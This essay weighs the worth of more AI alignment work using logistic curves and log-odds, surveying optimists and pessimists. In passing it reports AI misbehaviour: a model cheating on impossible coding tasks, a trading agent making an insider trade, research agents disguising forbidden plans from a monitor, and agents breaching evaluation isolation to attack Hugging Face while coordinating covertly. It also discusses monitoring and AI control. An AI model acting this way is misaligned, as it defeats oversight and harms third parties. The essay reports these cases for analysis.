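Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and one of the best-known pessimists about alignment, popularised the idea in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue about software security. In it, Amber has invested in a drone company whose head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype works. She asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him. When Coral calls the project hopeless, Amber replies that raising its chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would still be very valuable.

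Coral answers that distances on a logistic curve are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points". The odds against the project might be 1,000,000:1. If she is tactful and Topaz listens, she might improve them fivefold, to 200,000:1. In percentages, she says, the chance goes from 0.0% to 0.0%. She adds that a project with a 15% chance would be on the part of the curve where it could make sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%.

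Amber wrongly assumes that a similar amount of work can add ten percentage points from any starting point. Going from one in a million to 10% would multiply the odds by about 111,000. Coral's own examples also differ greatly. Going from 15% to 30% multiplies the odds by 2.4, but going from 15% to 80% multiplies them by almost 23, far more than she hopes to achieve with Topaz.

The improvement is four in a million. Rounding it to 0.0% is reasonable when the goal is a secure drone company, but if the goal were human survival, an improvement that small would be well worth one conversation. To decide whether something is worth doing, Coral would still have to multiply the gain by the stakes and compare the result with what else she could do with the time.

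The numbers are invented, and a story about a careless executive is not evidence that the odds against solving alignment are close to a million to one, or that alignment follows a logistic curve. But there are two general arguments for using a logistic curve.

One argument for the logistic curve starts from how research fields tend to progress. In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and have little to do with how useful the solutions are. About as many problems would take 100 researcher-years as would take 10, and solving the harder group would be about as beneficial but take ten times the effort. Each tenfold increase in total effort would then add about as much benefit as the one before. If every result also multiplied the odds of success by a similar amount, the log-odds would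 rise steadily with the logarithm of effort, as the logistic curve requires.

Cotton-Barratt tested the logarithmic approximation on a model field of 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the last, with people working on all of them in parallel. When total effort doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of another unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He expects the approximation to be worst near the beginning and end of a field, and to fail if one discovery matters far more than the rest. Both exceptions could apply to alignment, because it is a young field and some researchers believe it has a central difficulty that most current work avoids.

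In the other argument, research has to reach some standard of quality for alignment to succeed. Quality depends partly on luck, and extra work raises the average. If luck follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal), each unit of average quality adds the same amount to the log-odds of success, wherever the standard lies. This may explain why an optimist and a pessimist could agree about how much a piece of research improves the odds. The argument leaves open how much effort it takes to raise the average, and the logistic distribution is chosen for convenience.

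### Log-odds as a unit of progress

The earlier comparison between cutting risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% shows that the apparent size of an improvement depends on the unit.

| | Risk falls from 10% to 1% | Risk falls from 99% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added to success | 9 | 9 |
| Chance of success multiplied by | 1.1 | 10 |
| Risk divided by | 10 | 1.1 |
| Odds of success multiplied by | 11 | 11 |

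The first cut divides the *risk* by ten, and the second multiplies the *chance of success* by ten. The forum participant who thought both cuts would make the future ten times as valuable in expectation seems to have mixed up two of these rows.

Raising the probability of success from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds of success by 11. Raising it from 1% to 10% does the same, because the probability of failure then falls from 99% to 90%, the reverse of the first change. Both changes add 9 percentage points, but in general the number of points added by a given improvement in the odds depends on the starting probability. An 11-fold improvement starting from 50% would add about 42 points.

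Yudkowsky's 2022 post about MIRI's strategy assumed that humanity would probably fail and proposed measuring contributions by how much they raise the log-odds of survival. In base 2, the unit is a bit, and each added bit doubles the odds. A logistic curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so a pessimist can record progress that would disappear in a rounded percentage.

One commenter disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims but liked its unit, the bit. He thought that people with very different views would find it easier to agree that something was worth a bit than that it halved the risk. He imagined a spectacular research success that lowered his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. These changes look very different in percentages, but the odds of survival rise by similar factors: 2.25 in his view (from 4 to 9) and 2.02 in Yudkowsky's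 (from 1/99 to 1/49). They would roughly agree about how good the research was, but disagree about how much difficulty remained.

Another commenter explained this with a combination lock in a dark room, where nobody can see how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 provides 3.32 bits of information, because it rules out nine of the ten digits. Two people can agree on that even if one believes there are three dials and the other believes there are ten. But if they have only one attempt at opening the lock, the digit raises the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 with three dials, and from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a billion with ten. The gain is ten million times larger with three dials. People who agree on the number of bits can therefore disagree almost without limit about how much the clue is worth.

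Log-odds are therefore useful for judging how much a piece of work contributes, but not for deciding how much to pay for it. A funder who valued every bit equally would pay as much to move one problem from 99% to 99.5% as to move another from 50% to 67%, although the second gain is 34 times as large. Projects on the same problem can be compared in bits without this distortion, because they all start from the same probability, so bits and percentage points rank them in the same order.

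Some readers of the 2022 post doubted that the unit added anything. One had the impression that it mainly made the problem more motivating to think about, and had never seen an argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for the mathematics to matter. This seems a fair criticism of precise figures, since nobody can measure whether a paper was worth 0.01 bits or 0.02. But using the unit still helps people avoid Amber's mistake of assuming that a project at 0% could gain ten percentage points as easily as one at 50%.

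### One average, different worlds

The slope k·p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, but a person who puts the probability of success at 50% may not believe alignment is at the steepest part of the curve. Their 50% can be an average over several scenarios, none of which has a probability of success close to 50%.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates tried to show how much averages of risk estimates conceal. He divided the route to an AI catastrophe into six steps, asked 42 people for the probability of each, and repeatedly multiplied together answers from different respondents to produce a distribution of risks. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, and that a small number of very dangerous possibilities raise the average. His headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of the odds. For someone who accepts the distribution, the chance of catastrophe is its ordinary mean,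 which is almost 10%.

Readers of *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed about what a distribution of probabilities could mean. One commenter imagined two respondents who both put P(doom) at 50%. The first is certain how difficult alignment is and thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. A survey that records only their answers cannot distinguish them, and the commenter suspected that most real respondents resemble the second.

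Another commenter argued that the distinction matters for tractability. If the risk is either 1% or 99%, and success is logistic in effort, more work probably achieves little in either case. The person he was arguing with asked how this differed from a half chance of a 27% risk and a half chance of a 73% risk, since both average to 50%. If the same work improves the odds of success fivefold in every world, it raises the average chance of success by about 2 percentage points in the first case and about 29 in the second.

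| Belief about the chance of success | Average before | Average after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for certain | 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| Half chance each of 27% and 73% | 50% | 79.0% | 29.0 |
| Half chance each of 1% and 99% | 50% | 52.3% | 2.3 |

In the last row, the work adds 3.8 points in the hard world and 0.8 in the easy one, which average to 2.3. Three people who agree on P(doom), on the shape of the curve and on how much the research improves the odds can still differ 14-fold about what it achieves. For small amounts of work the rule is

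average slope = k × [p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p)],

where p̄ is the average chance of success and Var(p) is its variance across worlds, which measures how far they spread around the average. In the last row the variance is 0.24, which cancels nearly all of the 0.25 that a 50% average would otherwise give.

The person who had asked the question also objected that an argument about tractability needs its own model, one that can support statements such as "X amount of effort would change the probability of catastrophe from 21% to 16%". A distribution of risks alone can't support such statements. The coin toss in 2040 shows why he was right. It has a 50% chance of a good outcome and no variance between worlds, so the logistic formula would give it the steepest possible slope, but more research can't influence a fair coin. The table above depends entirely on the added assumption that work improves the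 odds fivefold in every world. If work improved the odds fivefold in the hard world and did nothing in the easy one, the gain in the last row would be 1.9 points. If the hard world were hopeless, the gain would be at most 0.4 points.

The discussion also produced an example in which the distribution is clearly useful. A couple buy a house believing that it has about a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells them that houses in the area wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the others have a 1% chance. For the average to be 10%, there must be about an 18% chance that Smith wired theirs. Rewiring would cut the annual risk by 49 percentage points in a Smith house and not at all in any other, so they should find out who wired theirs before paying for it. Research that showed whether alignment was easy or hard could be valuable for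 the same reason, even if it did nothing to solve the problem, provided that people would act differently depending on the answer.

One reader objected that unless these risks are objective chances, like the bias of a coin, the couple should combine everything they know into one probability of a fire. That is the right figure for insurance, because the premium depends on it, but it is a poor guide to rewiring because the effect of rewiring depends on which house they own.

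### Thresholds, increasing returns and work in sequence

Everything calculated from the logistic curve depends on k, and a dispute about k can matter more than a dispute about p. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that practically all the difficulty of alignment lies in reaching a design that is less than certain to kill everyone. He thinks that once people have such a design, they could probably bring the risk below 5% with "only slightly more effort".

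If "less than certain" means a 1% chance of survival, raising that chance to 95% multiplies the odds by 1,881. That would take 1,881 times the effort if k is 1. k would have to be about 11 for a doubling of effort to be enough, and about 79 for a 10% increase to be enough. With k at 79, the slope at a 1% chance of success is 0.78, three times the slope at 50% when k is 1. So a pessimist who believes in a sharp threshold should expect a great deal from extra work if they think people are close to it, and almost nothing if they think people are far below it.

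Uncertainty about where the threshold lies flattens the curve again. Each possible threshold produces a steep rise at a different level of effort, and averaging over them gives a gentle slope, which is why Cotton-Barratt's all-or-nothing problems have smooth returns. Yudkowsky's statement is about how success depends on effort near the threshold, so it is consistent with someone believing in a small k because they have no idea where the threshold is.

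Some thresholds remain after the averaging because part of the work is predictable. Cotton-Barratt describes a task that combines a part of unknown difficulty with a repetitive part that takes 1,000 units of effort. If the unknown part could take anywhere from 1 to 10,000 units, with each doubling equally likely, the chance of success is zero until total effort reaches about 1,000 units, then rises very quickly.

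| Total effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0% |
| 1,100 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 75% |
| 4,000 | 87% |

Doubling effort from 500 to 1,000 units adds nothing to the probability of success, the next doubling adds 75 percentage points, and the one after that adds 12. Neither a single logistic curve nor the rule of equal gains per doubling fits this pattern. Early effort can still be worthwhile if others will supply the rest, because the later gains depend on the first 1,000 units. Alignment could have a fixed component of this kind if, for instance, any solution required an expensive testing programme.

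Cotton-Barratt also describes the reverse case, in which people know of a slow but reliable method and are unsure whether a faster one exists. If the slow method takes 100,000 units of effort, the last few units needed to reach that total are worth far more than one would predict from the curve at lower totals.

Increasing returns can be consistent with the logistic curve, which bends upwards at the bottom. For example, suppose a project needs ten parts to work, and each has an independent 80% chance, for an overall chance of 10.7%. Raising one part to 90% adds 1.3 percentage points. Raising the others one at a time adds more each time, until the tenth adds 3.9 points and brings the overall chance to 34.9%. Each improvement raises the odds by a fairly steady 14% to 19%. Assuming that every improvement adds as many percentage points as the first would underestimate the total gain by almost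 half. Software security has something like this structure, since MIRI's Coral insists that builders have to make every exposed part of a system robust.

Adding one person has a slightly different pattern of effects from doubling effort. When k is 1, each additional person raises the chance of success by less than the one before. When k is 2, each person adds more than the one before until the chance of success reaches 25%, and less after that. A small field with a low chance of success might therefore gain more from its second thousand people than from its first, whereas logarithmic returns imply the opposite.

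Returns can also diminish faster than any of these models allow. If lines of research differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and people can tell roughly which are best, they will pursue the best ones first. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* points out that progress then approaches a ceiling. For instance, if the best line yields one unit of progress and each later line yields a tenth as much as the one before, all the lines together yield less than 1.12 units. The post notes that this looks similar to logarithmic progress over a substantial range of effort, so steady progress to date could not rule out a nearby ceiling.

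Measuring effort in researcher-years is misleading when the work has to happen in sequence. 1,000 people working for ten years and 10,000 people working for one both count as 10,000 researcher-years, but they aren't equivalent if each experiment depends on the result of the last. Suppose alignment takes ten such experiments of a year each. If dangerous systems arrive in eight years, doubling the number of researchers doesn't help unless it makes the experiments faster. If they arrive in twelve, doubling the number doesn't help either, because the existing researchers finish in time.

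How much sequence matters depends partly on whether researchers can check their work as they go. Suppose each of six steps offers ten options, only one of them right. Researchers who can recognise the right option at each step need at most 60 attempts, but they may need a million if they discover mistakes only at the end. Each further step would multiply that million by ten. Better ways to check partial solutions could then be worth more than a large increase in the number of people searching, and would also make the search easier to divide among them.

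When the arrival date of dangerous systems is uncertain, saving time raises the probability of success gradually, much as added effort does when the difficulty of the problem is uncertain. Suppose dangerous systems are equally likely to arrive at any point in the next twenty years. Ten one-year experiments run one after another would have a 50% chance of finishing first. Extra staff would raise that chance to 62.5% if they shortened each experiment to nine months, for a total of seven and a half years, but they would not change it if each experiment still took a year.

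## How optimists conclude that more alignment work is worth little

Optimists who think alignment needs no more work usually give one or more of four reasons, which concern different quantities. They seldom argue from the shape of a logistic curve, on which extra effort adds little once success is nearly certain.

| Reason for thinking more work is worth little | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds without special effort | The default success probability, p(0) |
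| Companies will do the work because they need usable products | Whether companies would have supplied the extra effort anyway |
| Future AI systems will do the research | Whether AI systems would have supplied it anyway |
| Only a small risk remains | The most that extra effort could add, 1 − p(E) |

Let r be the share of the extra effort that somebody else would have supplied anyway. The gain is then

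p(E + (1 − r)ΔE) − p(E).

If a funder pays for 100 researchers and companies respond by hiring 80 fewer people for the same work, r is 80% and the funder has added only 20 researchers. If r is 100%, the funder adds nothing, even if P(doom) is 90%. A pessimist could therefore believe that companies or AI systems would do any extra work anyway, and have the same reason as an optimist not to fund it.

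### Alignment by default

In late 2025 the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso published the essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* He wrote that he was fairly convinced, though not certain, that "intent-alignment is basically happening". The classic worry is that training an AI system hard on an imperfect measure of success will make it value things its developers don't. He saw companies training models harder and harder in this way and getting models that were cleverer and better at following their developers' intentions.

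Garriga-Alonso cites an Apollo Research experiment in which a model acting as a stock trader made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its managers. He thinks the model had inferred that the managers wanted the trade. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who built lie detectors that read a model's internal activity and then trained the model against them. Its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%.

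He expects each aligned model to help supervise a slightly more capable successor. He recommends working on other problems instead, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger of a permanent dictator.

His "default" includes a great deal of work. The essay recommends that people still do "all the obvious things for alignment", and in an exchange with an Anthropic researcher he agreed that the situation would be terrible if everyone working on the problem stopped. He thought the current level of investment was enough and that *other* people should do something else. He believes that p(E) is high and that the curve is nearly flat beyond E, but he doesn't claim that p(0) is high. The lie-detector result doesn't support a high p(0) either, since removing four-fifths of the lies took dedicated research.

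Readers disputed how well current models behave. One pointed to Anthropic's own report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35% of impossible coding tasks, even when it was told to report that a task was infeasible. Another posted a conversation in which ChatGPT invented quotations from a scanned document. They argued about whether this was a lie or an ordinary error, and Garriga-Alonso conceded that it was "a bit of an update".

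Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, is also an optimist, but he places much less weight on the good behaviour of today's models. He explained why in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025 and published in 2026. He became worried about misalignment because people might be unable to oversee systems more capable than themselves, or to follow reasoning alien to them. Current systems don't yet pose those problems, so he thinks success in aligning them is weak evidence about the future.

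He is optimistic mainly because he finds no compelling argument that catastrophic misalignment happens by default. He agrees, for example, that developers could easily train a system to be deceptive by accidentally rewarding deception. But he expects them to train systems on tasks that last a week or a month at most, not a year. Such training would naturally produce a system that cheats to get a high score within that time, whereas taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal. He still considers catastrophe plausible, because deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones.

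As in 2019, Shah expects many problems to appear early enough for researchers to fix them. He acknowledges an exception for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because methods tested before that point would have to keep working after it. He concludes that the arguments justify "a significant amount of effort", and he has made this work his career. He can be optimistic about the default outcome and still value extra work highly because he thinks the remaining danger is real and that research can reduce it.

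### What improves as models become more capable

If alignment needs no special effort, measures of safety should improve as models become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested which measures do. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

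Ren and colleagues found that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks developers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so these alignment benchmarks were hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could build a larger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety. An optimist could take the same result as evidence that this kind of alignment will improve as models become more capable, even without more alignment work.

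But people prefer competent answers, so a model can score well on these benchmarks by being competent, whatever its aims. Later tests of harmful behaviour gave different results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its Chatbot Arena rating. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and also among the most likely to take the dangerous action.

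In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers pooled 40 models. Small samples can be very misleading here, since an apparent trade-off between two of their other safety measures, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18.

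*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) compares models within the same family, which removes some of the differences between companies. It uses scenarios to test how well models apply human rights to people's lives, and its scores include physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points worse on harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and 0.11 points better on harm.

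These studies are evidence against the idea that safety comes automatically with capability, but they don't measure p(0), because companies had already given most of the models some safety training. An experiment by FAR AI, which Garriga-Alonso cites, comes closer to measuring it. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. With that training, larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to improve. So capability may make safety work more effective without replacing it.

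### Companies that need usable products

A company can't sell an assistant that ignores its customers, so it has a reason to do at least some alignment work unprompted. Rohin Shah wrote in an older issue of his newsletter that he probably disagreed with pessimists about how well AI researchers would fix the failures they noticed. He expected real solutions, and thought pessimists expected superficial repairs that would fail on more powerful systems. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gives a recent version of the optimistic view in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models."

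Shah's account of jailbreaks supports this. A year or two before the 2025 interview, outsiders were citing successful jailbreaks as proof that companies couldn't align their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind hadn't tried to prevent jailbreaks, because its models weren't yet capable enough for misuse to be a concern. Once they were, the company started working on defences. Anyone who had extrapolated from its earlier inaction would have underestimated how much work it would later do.

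However, customers notice only some failures. They will complain about an assistant that deletes their files, but a system that behaves well until it can take over would still sell in the meantime. Shah also says that DeepMind "didn't need to have" the AGI safety team it has funded for years. He means this as evidence that the company cares, but it also implies that commercial need alone would not have produced the team.

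Even companies that care can make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah estimates that a model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints, including speed, language support and following instructions, and a change that improves one can unexpectedly damage others. In the highlights Robert Wiblin published with the interview, Shah says his team has plenty of ideas and needs more people to implement them. An outside idea may therefore add little, even if nobody at the company would have thought of it. Shah would be more interested in a dataset that improves a safety measure without harming the other obvious measures.

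The outside research that Shah considers most useful to DeepMind shows how hard r is to estimate. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, developed methods called AI control, which aim to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned. DeepMind had always planned to monitor its systems, so Redwood's contribution was a way to evaluate how well monitoring works, not the monitoring itself. This influenced how Shah thinks about the problem.

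The chance that a company would replace an outsider's work also depends on how different the work is from the company's own. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the leading companies have broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. Irving thinks the plans could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that they will. His new nonprofit, Resolution, is pursuing several neglected approaches instead. Companies are unlikely to duplicate these, so r should be low. However, some approaches are neglected because they are unpromising.

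### Research by future AI systems

Well before AI systems could do any alignment research, people argued for postponing it. The economist Robin Hanson, whose views Shah summarised in the same newsletter, thought that perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem and that most other effort would be wasted until there was a concrete design to work on. AI systems that do research are another reason to wait, because later work could be much cheaper as well as better informed.

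Shah thinks alignment research will largely keep pace with capabilities. In his view it consists mostly of finding out what is going wrong with current models, forecasting what will go wrong with the next few, and doing fairly normal machine-learning research to fix it. Work on capabilities is very similar, so an AI system that greatly accelerates one should be able to accelerate the other, provided that companies spend the computing power on it. He admits that the differences are large today but expects them to shrink. (He is less hopeful about governance.)

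In the model of problems of unknown difficulty, help from AI systems would lower the value of present research. Suppose people will put in 100,000 researcher-years, and alignment could require anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million. If AI systems add the equivalent of another 900,000 researcher-years in time, the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%. The chance that one more human researcher-year turns failure into success falls from about 1 in 920,000 to 1 in 9.2 million. This tenfold fall applies only to work that AI systems could do equally well later.

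In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems can already do some of this work. They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model, testing them on three to five benchmarks and building on one another's results. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

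For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For seven of the failures, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long costs about $130 at the researchers' estimate of $4 per agent per hour, not counting the training hardware. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, so eight hours cost $1,200.

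The contest favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again. Their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The people submitted an idea and had no chance to improve it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the contest as a direct comparison.

They also started 30 runs from the human ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that another person proposing training methods for failures that already have good benchmarks would now add little. However, all the agents began by reading the existing literature, so the result doesn't show that they could manage without human research. In a single trial on sycophancy, the agents achieved 29% of the possible improvement with the literature review and 21% without it.

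People had also built the benchmarks, without which the agents would have had nothing to improve. The study doesn't cover failures that nobody has identified or that are hard to measure, and the researchers warn that alignment may progress more slowly than capabilities once failures appear only in tasks lasting days. Their monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by luck, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer.

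*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, focuses on tasks whose results can't be checked with benchmarks. It argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Nobody can safely test whether a very powerful system would misbehave when given the chance, so researchers have to interpret indirect evidence. If they use human approval to train AI systems to do research, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

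Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose five tests each have a 20% chance of missing a misaligned system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 5% chance that all five fail because they share a wrong assumption, the chance of missing the system is at least 5%, over 150 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more common in research done by AI agents, because many of the agents will have the same weights and training. They argue for this but don't estimate how often it would happen.

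If they are right, work on checking AI systems' research could become more valuable as those systems do more of it. In the earlier example, suppose the AI systems' 900,000 researcher-years help only if people can tell good results from bad, and there is a 60% chance that people can. The overall chance of success is then 65%. Raising that 60% to 61% would add 0.25 percentage points, as much as about 5,000 more researcher-years of ordinary research. Nobody knows how much work it would take to gain that one point. The example assumes that bad research by AI systems is merely useless, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

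### Agents outside their authorised scope

Several incidents in 2026 tested the optimists' expectations in less artificial conditions. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

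These cases weaken the argument that alignment succeeds without special effort, especially Garriga-Alonso's observation that more capable models keep getting better at following their developers' intentions. The agents went beyond those intentions even though their developers had large alignment teams. The cases affect Shah's view less. METR thought the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which resembles the short-term pursuit of a high score that Shah predicted. He said in the interview that he would change his mind a great deal if a system were caught trying to plant a security flaw so that it could copy itself out of the company, but the known facts of these incidents fall short of that.

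The evidence for the argument about usable products is mixed. As the argument predicts, OpenAI held back a model that it presumably wanted to sell, and it now has a strong commercial reason of its own to fix the problem. But the break-ins happened during testing, before any customer could refuse to buy the product. A company that shelves a release could also still use the model internally, where it might help build the next one.

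The argument that future AI systems will do the research is weakened most, because it depends on delegating work to many agents and trusting their reports. Agents that communicate when they are supposed to be isolated could also defeat safeguards that rely on one agent independently checking another. People may still solve these problems in time, but until they do, it is hard to leave the work of containing and checking these agents to the agents themselves.

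### When only a small risk remains

A remaining risk of 5% limits the gain from more work to five percentage points, but the actual gain depends on how much of that risk the work would remove:

gain = [1 − p(E)] × share of the remaining risk removed.

If more work cuts a 5% risk of failure by a tenth, it raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 40 million lives on average, even without counting future generations. If the work cost $10 billion, that would be $250 per life.

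| Remaining risk | Share removed by extra work | Gain in points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 40 million |
| 5% | 1 in 10 | 0.5 | 40 million |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 400,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 0.01 | 800,000 |

The pessimist in the first row puts the risk ten times higher than the optimist in the second row, but they expect the same benefit from extra work. The two people who put the risk at 5% expect benefits that differ by a factor of a hundred. If extra work removes a given share of the remaining risk, its benefit is smaller when that risk is small. But to conclude that the benefit is negligible, an optimist also needs an estimate of that share.

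On a logistic curve with k = 1, cutting a 5% risk by a tenth would take about 12% more effort. If k were only 0.1, it would take about three times the present effort. Doubling the odds of success roughly halves any small risk, so someone who lowers their estimate of the risk from 5% to 1% should divide the expected benefit of the same improvement by about five.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views Rohin Shah summarised alongside his own, estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, which was optimistic by the standards of the field. He thought a concerted effort by longtermists could cut the loss to 5%, and he considered that work very valuable. The field was much more neglected when he made this estimate than it is today, so the estimate doesn't show that another concerted effort would halve the loss again.

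Optimists also have reason to choose work that would help if they are wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that alignment is easy and certain to succeed, and a 10% chance that it is hard and succeeds only half the time. The overall risk of failure is then 5%. Research that reduces the effort alignment takes in the easy case doesn't change the chance of success, but raising the chance in the hard case from 50% to 55% adds half a percentage point overall. Shah's concerns about overseeing superhuman systems belong to the hard case, since he sees little sign of these problems in current models.

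Half a point may still be less than the same people could achieve elsewhere. If they could lower another equally serious risk by a full point, they should work on that instead. Garriga-Alonso's advice to move on to other problems could be right for this reason, but in his essay he doesn't estimate what extra work would achieve on alignment or on any of the problems he prefers.

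## How pessimists conclude that more alignment work is worth little

MIRI has also mostly moved away from alignment research, for almost the opposite reason to Garriga-Alonso's. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI moved to the alignment problem around 2003. In 2017 it began an engineering-heavy research programme. According to Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, that programme had "largely failed" by the end of 2020.

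In MIRI's 2024 strategy update, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would therefore put policy and communications ahead of research, and press governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon wrote that MIRI had also changed its strategy because the public and policymakers had responded to warnings in 2023 better than it expected.

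MIRI did not expect the new plan to succeed either. Bourgon called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us" but added that "all other plans we know of seem even less likely to succeed". The choice, however, depends on how much MIRI's staff would raise each plan's chance of success, not on which plan is likelier to succeed. If they could raise either the chance of a halt from 3% to 3.1% or the chance of a technical solution from 1% to 1.5%, they should do research because it would add more. The newly receptive audience is a better argument for the switch, because it suggests that extra policy work would achieve more than it used to.

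MIRI has held to this position. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments act together to suspend frontier AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares then made the case to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that the challenge is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill" (quoted in Kraus's 2025 review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In *Resources for Chapter 13*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe a long global ban on advanced AI development as "the only real path forward".

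MIRI's pessimism is specifically about what technical work can achieve before somebody builds a superintelligence. MIRI wants far more work on stopping anyone from building one, and it still supports some alignment research.

Four arguments can lead a pessimist to think that technical alignment work is worth little. Success may be so unlikely that even a large relative improvement in the odds adds almost nothing. There may be too little time to finish the work. Developers may not use a solution even if researchers find one. Other dangers may destroy the future anyway, which reduces the value of removing this one.

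Let t be the chance that researchers find a working method in time, a the chance that developers then use it, and V the value of a future without a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If there is no other way to avoid that catastrophe, the chance of success is t × a, and the value of extra research is

Δt × a × V.

The arguments from long odds and lack of time imply that Δt is small, and the argument that developers will ignore solutions implies that *a* is small. All three therefore concern the slope of the response curve. The argument from other dangers implies a lower V, the value of success, but doesn't affect the slope, so a person could accept it and still think that research has a large effect on whether alignment succeeds.

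### Very long odds

In his 2022 post about MIRI's strategy, Yudkowsky applied the logistic curve to his own effort. He wrote that he had fought hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, where the curve is steeper, and that he was now trying a little less hard because doubling the chance would only take it "from 0% to 0%".

According to Kraus, he also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If everyone has the same 0.5% chance of surviving, doubling the odds of survival would raise that chance to almost 1%. With 8.3 billion people alive, that would save 41 million lives on average. If doubling the odds cost $10 billion, each life saved would cost about $240.

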